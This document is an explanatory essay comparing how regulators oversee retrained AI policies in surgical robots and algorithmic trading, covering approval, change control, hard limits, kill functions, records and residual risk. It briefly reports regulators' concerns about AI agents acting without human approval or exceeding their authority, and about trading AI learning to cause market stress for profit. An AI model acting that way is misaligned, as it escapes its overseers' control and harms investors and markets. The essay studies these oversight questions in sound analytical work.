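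The EU regulates how firms carry out this internal approval. Its technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. A firm must test an algorithm separately from its live trading systems. It must check that the algorithm will not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it will keep working in stressed markets. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise its use. This is a real check, but the person who authorises the algorithm works for the firm that hopes to profit from it.

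### Control of changes

A regulator's approval covers the version it examined, so it needs a way to deal with later versions. If a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety, the maker normally has to apply to the FDA again. Software that improves with every batch of data could therefore require many applications.

Congress created an alternative in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a maker doesn't need to notify the FDA again of a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits this plan with its original application, and the FDA reviews both together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

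- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their likely impact

The maker of a suturing robot might plan to retrain its policy every six months on new recordings, including some of scarred tissue. The plan would specify the test stitches and the highest acceptable failure rate. If the retrained policy passed, the maker could release it without asking the FDA. The maker couldn't use the plan to turn the robot into a cutting robot, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive.

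The FDA's recommendations aren't binding. An earlier version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), covered continuous learning as well as retraining by hand. It advised makers to test on data not used in training, generally from several sites that had not supplied training data. That would make it harder for a policy to pass just by learning one hospital's habits. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out that that version's draft had limited the plans to machine learning, while the final text extended them to AI-enabled device software in general.

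The plans seem to have been used mainly for retraining. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the FDA had authorised plans through all three of its main routes but no adaptive AI devices.

The law also stops the plans from adding to predicate creep. The statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, bars anyone from using a version changed under a plan as a predicate. A competitor has to compare its robot with the version the FDA originally cleared, however many times the maker has retrained it since.

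Similarly, the AI Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, but changes that the maker planned in advance and described in its original documentation don't count as substantial.

In trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm to test and authorise the first version of an algorithm and every "substantial update" to it. Before release, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments and trading venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. It must also record when it made a material change, what the change was, who made it and who approved it.

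The regulation doesn't specify whether new parameters count as a substantial update. A fund that retrains a network every night changes all 48,601 parameters without changing any code. The fund might argue that only the code is the algorithm, or that it approved the nightly process once and needn't approve each result. The second argument resembles a change control plan, except that no regulator has reviewed the tests and the pass mark.

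US rules focus more on the people behind trading algorithms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires those primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithm to pass an examination and register. The rule makes it easier to find the person who changed an algorithm, but it doesn't require anyone else to review the change.

### Hard limits on action

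The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is the clearest example of oversight that doesn't depend on how an algorithm works. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It applies to any broker that trades directly on an exchange or lets clients trade through its connection. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must reject it if it would take the client or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, if its price or size is outside set limits, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so a client can't switch them off. The broker must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

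The rule lets each broker choose its own numerical limits. Suppose the pension fund's policy sells 400,000 shares a day at about $40 each, or $16 million in total. The broker might reject any order above 5,000 shares and stop the fund after $20 million in a day. If an error multiplied the order by 100, these limits would block nearly all of it. If the policy sold 0.1% too cheaply, every order would pass the limits, but the fund would lose $16,000 a day, or about $4 million over 250 similar days.

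The EU standard requires similar checks before each order, covering its price, value and volume and the number of messages the firm sends. It also requires a throttle that switches a strategy off after a set number of trades, until a member of staff turns it on again.

Exchanges set limits on the whole market. In the US, a circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%, unless it is nearly the end of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have price bands, which for most large companies are normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading can't return inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

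The evidence that limits work is mixed and depends on the limit. Knight Capital lost $460 million a year after the market access rule took effect. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The rule was sound, and a working limit would have stopped the loss at a tiny fraction of that. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule.

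Circuit breakers are harder to judge, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them. The US market reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020. It never fell 13%, but it closed above the level at which trading had stopped only on the last of those days. On 24 August 2015, the bands for individual securities caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders couldn't easily compare a fund's price with the prices of the shares it held, which probably made some of the swings worse. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. Its thresholds of 5% and 7% were close together, and investors may have rushed to sell before the second shut the market.

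Surgery has no general equivalent of the market access rule. EU device law requires makers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings. The maker works out the limits for each robot. The 5 mm limit on drift in the rabbit operations, for example, was set for that experiment. A single limit for all of surgery would be difficult to write, since a force that is safe on bone could tear bowel. A trading limit of $20 million means the same thing every day, but a surgical limit that suits one operation could be wrong for the next patient.

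### Live intervention

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
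- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

The hospital will have to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The July amendment weakened a separate duty. Organisations now have to support their staff in learning about AI, whereas the original law required them to ensure that staff knew enough about it.

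Article 14 covers most of what a supervisor needs, but it doesn't mention reaction time. A robot could have a well-designed stop button and still move too fast for any surgeon to press it in time. A notified body could still object, because the measures have to match the risk, and the maker might then have to slow the blade near delicate tissue. No one can know before 2028 whether notified bodies will read Article 14 so strictly. The article also calls for the surgeon to be aware of overreliance, but the studies of endoscopists give little reason to think that awareness prevents it.

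Stopping isn't always safe in surgery, either. In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues consider a surgeon who operates remotely and loses the connection. They suggest that the robot might then switch to autonomous operation to save the patient, and they ask who would be responsible if it made an error after that.

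A stop is easier to define in trading than in surgery. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling everyone's. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds.

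A fast program can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the alert and uses the kill function. The kill function also can't reverse trades. If it stops a fund that has bought shares in one market and is about to sell similar ones in another, the fund is left holding the shares it bought. The kill function is useful mainly as a second line of defence, once automatic limits have kept the loss small enough for a person to deal with.

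### Records for later review

Trading firms keep far more detailed records than hospitals do. In the US, a central audit trail follows each order for listed shares and options from its origin to its cancellation or sale. In the EU, high-frequency firms must keep their order records for five years, with clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds. When a firm reports a trade, it must identify any algorithm that made the investment decision or carried out the order. However, the identifier belongs to a set of computer code or a strategy, so a retrained network could well trade under the same identifier.

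In surgery, most legal duties begin with an incident. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. In the EU, the limit for most serious incidents is 15 days. A robot control policy slightly worse than its predecessor may not cause anything a surgeon recognises as a malfunction. She might blame a leaking row of stitches on poor tissue, and nobody would report it.

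The AI Act will add to these records. High-risk systems will have to log events automatically, and makers and hospitals will have to keep the logs for at least six months. The maker will also need a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The July amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan.

O'Sullivan and colleagues want a live and complete record of everything an autonomous surgical robot does, so that a qualified surgeon can review it when something goes wrong. They also want to ban software changes during an operation, and to suspend new operations until the hospital has installed all security updates. The ban would prevent the robot from learning continuously while it operates, but would allow the maker to retrain it between patients. Each operation's record would then belong to one known version of the software.

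*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that constant recording could discourage teams from taking on high-risk patients. But it describes the usual alternative, the written operating note, as subjective and incomplete. A hospital could reduce this deterrent effect by recording the robot's movements and software version without using the data to rank surgeons.

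### New steps on AI in trading

Regulators in 2025 and 2026 mostly applied these existing rules to AI instead of writing a new system of approval.

In June 2025, the US SEC withdrew a proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to address conflicts of interest in their use of predictive software. The proposal concerned how firms influence investors more than how they execute orders. FINRA's annual oversight report, published that December, created no new requirements but warned brokers about AI agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or leave reasoning that is hard to trace.

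The UK's FCA also chose not to write rules specifically for AI. In April 2025, the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that AI models might take similar positions and worsen a shock, or even learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. In August, the FCA published a review of how trading firms control their algorithms, which described good practice and gaps. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised the UK authorities for waiting to see what happens and called for AI-specific stress tests. In the EU, the July 2026 amendment left trading outside the high-risk list.

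Asian regulators went further in some respects. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines that cover AI agents and apply to all financial institutions. Chinese exchanges introduced detailed rules on program trading in July 2025, with extra requirements for firms that send at least 300 orders and cancellations a second.

India's February 2025 rules come closest to device approval. They require each algorithm that brokers offer to retail investors to be registered with an exchange and to carry an identifier on its orders. If users can't see the algorithm's logic, the provider must register as a research analyst, keep a report on how the algorithm works, and register it again if the logic changes. As in the EU, a provider could argue that retraining changes only the parameters, not the logic. But if a neural network's parameters don't count as logic, it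 has almost no logic to register.

### One retrained policy in each sector

| Form of oversight | Surgery | Trading | When it would reveal a retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | The FDA or a notified body examines the device | The firm tests and authorises its own algorithm | Only if the change needs fresh approval |
| Control of changes | A new application, unless a plan covers the change | New tests for a substantial update in the EU; fewer rules in the US | If the maker or firm classes retraining as a significant change |
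| Hard limits | The maker sets them for each robot | Brokers limit orders, and exchanges limit price moves | Only if the policy reaches a limit |
| Live intervention | The surgeon | Monitoring staff with a kill function | Only if something looks wrong at the time |
| Records | Incident reports and some logs | Nearly every order | If someone compares the two versions |

The suturing policy in this example fails on 1% of stitches in ordinary tissue and 20% in scarred tissue. After the maker retrains it on more scarred tissue, its failure rate falls to 10% in scarred tissue but rises to 1.5% in ordinary tissue. The change control plan permits any version with an overall failure rate below 2% on a test set in which 2% of the tissue is scarred.

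The new version's overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 1.7%, so it passes. The maker releases it, and the FDA doesn't review it again. At the hospital where 30% of cases involve scarring, the failure rate falls from 6.7% to about 4%. At a hospital like those in the test, it rises from 1.4% to 1.7%. A surgeon there is unlikely to notice about one extra failure in every 350 stitches, and the incident reports may never show it.

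The maker could have caught this with a separate pass mark for ordinary tissue and a large enough test. Each version would need about 4,000 ordinary stitches for the difference between 1% and 1.5% to be twice its standard error. The FDA's best opportunity to require this is when it first reviews the plan. After that, the change would appear in the maker's test results, but people outside the company might not see it.

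Suppose a broker retrains its execution policy, and the new version sells 80% of each order in the morning instead of 60%. In the EU, if the broker treats this as a substantial update, its staff test the new version for disorderly trading and broken limits. The new version passes, and someone signs off on it. In the US, the orders pass the market access checks because they are the usual size and reasonably priced. The people monitoring the desk have no reason to press the kill button.

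The change shows up in the records, where the morning sales add up to 80%. But someone has to decide to look, and then work out whether 80% is worse. Brokers must seek good results for their clients and review how well they do. In the US, many of these reviews are quarterly. Random price movements can easily hide a small loss over a quarter, as they hid the $800 fault, and the fund could spot the new schedule before it could prove any harm.

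A changed surgical policy is tested mainly before release, while outsiders may never test a changed trading policy unless it does something extreme. But a trading firm could reconstruct every action of the old and new versions years later, which many hospitals couldn't do.

### The cost of checking

The main objection to stricter approval is that it delays improvements, which harms patients if the delayed robot is safer. Lee and colleagues say robots at levels 4 and 5 might need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, which takes much more time and money than 510(k). They expect this to favour large companies and to leave specialties with small markets further behind.

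Suppose surgeons use a robot in 50,000 operations a year and it injures two patients in every 1,000. A retrained version would halve that rate. If reviewing the new version takes six months, 25 patients suffer injuries it would have prevented.

But nobody knows before the review whether the new version is better. Suppose nine updates in ten cut the rate from two injuries per 1,000 operations to one, and the tenth raises it to ten. Releasing every update immediately would then lower the rate by only 0.1 on average (0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 8 = −0.1). Over six months, the delay would cause about 2.5 extra injuries per update on average, instead of 25. If more than one update in nine raised the rate to ten, waiting would be safer even without counting harm after the six months.

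A change control plan is meant to provide most of this protection without the wait, because the maker can run the agreed tests in days. It works well if the tests can distinguish good updates from bad ones. No published study seems to have compared patient outcomes after changes made under a plan with outcomes after changes that the FDA reviewed separately, so the case for the plans still rests mainly on reasoning like this.

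Hard limits cost less and don't slow retraining, but they can block a good decision. For example, a fund that needs to sell quickly in a crisis may be stopped by its daily limit. Firms can let an authorised person raise the limit after a telephone call, which is reasonable as long as someone lowers it again. After Citigroup raised its limit on price moves, it didn't lower it again for over two years.

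### When leftover misbehaviour is acceptable

None of these controls removes all risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. Van Lier and colleagues think this should be the central question for autonomous robots. Many researchers try to match a robot's behaviour to human values as closely as possible, which they call alignment. Van Lier and colleagues argue that the match can never be perfect, because people disagree about which values to include and who should choose them, values change, and engineers can't encode them fully. Even a close match isn't always enough, since a robot that behaves well almost all the time may still do something intolerable.

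They therefore ask when the remaining misbehaviour is acceptable. Their starting point is residual risk, meaning the potential for harm that remains after people have taken the available precautions. The AI Act already requires makers of high-risk systems to judge this risk acceptable, but doesn't fully settle by what principles. Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions:

- The risk is limited. People have reduced it as far as reasonably possible, taking into account how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it could reach, and whether small harms add up.
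- It is justified. There is a public case for tolerating it that considers who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or compensation.
- The judgement stays open to revision as new facts emerge.

Their example is a playground. Children will fall, but the builders can keep the equipment low and the ground soft. If a metal slide starts to burn children because summers have become hotter, someone has to reconsider it.

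The knee robot shows why the second condition is needed. The risk looks limited overall because the robot injures fewer patients than surgeons working by hand, but patients with scarred knees would bear nearly all of it, while the benefits would go mostly to others. Patients with scarred knees also can't meaningfully consent if the maker never tested the robot on knees like theirs. The robot could become acceptable if the hospital used it only on unscarred knees. A change control plan might well use an average failure rate as its pass mark, but an average would not show that the risk falls mainly on one group.

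In trading, limits on each firm do little about harm that adds up across firms. Suppose 50 funds may each sell $20 million of shares in an hour, and all of them have bought similar policies from one supplier. Together they could sell $1 billion in an hour without any fund breaking its limit. Only a price band or circuit breaker would respond, and only after the price had moved. The second condition is a problem here too, because although a fund accepts the risk of its own policy, other investors who sell during the fall never agreed to that risk, and the fund's pensioners have probably never heard of the policy.

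Trading is better at revising its rules, because a firm can tighten a limit or withdraw an algorithm within minutes. But it can loosen a limit just as quickly, possibly without telling anyone. Surgical device makers have to justify a looser safety limit to a regulator or show that their plan allowed for it, so surgical rules are slower to change, whether they are being tightened or loosened.

Van Lier and colleagues also suggest introducing a robot in stages. Its makers first establish what it can and can't do, then experts in the field decide where people may use it and under what conditions. An organisation then tries it in gradually wider settings before individuals may use it privately. Trading firms in the EU already do something similar when they release an algorithm with limits on its markets and positions. A hospital could begin by using a robot on straightforward wounds and add scarred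 tissue only after reviewing the results.

Van Lier and colleagues haven't tried their proposal on a working system, and they don't specify who would oversee the stages. The phrase "as far as reasonably possible" is meant to settle disputes but leaves room for them, since a maker and an injured patient will have different ideas of what was reasonable. The three conditions work better as questions for a maker than as a pass-or-fail test for a robot. For the retrained suturing policy, the most useful question would be who is worse off under the new version, and whether anybody has told their surgeons.
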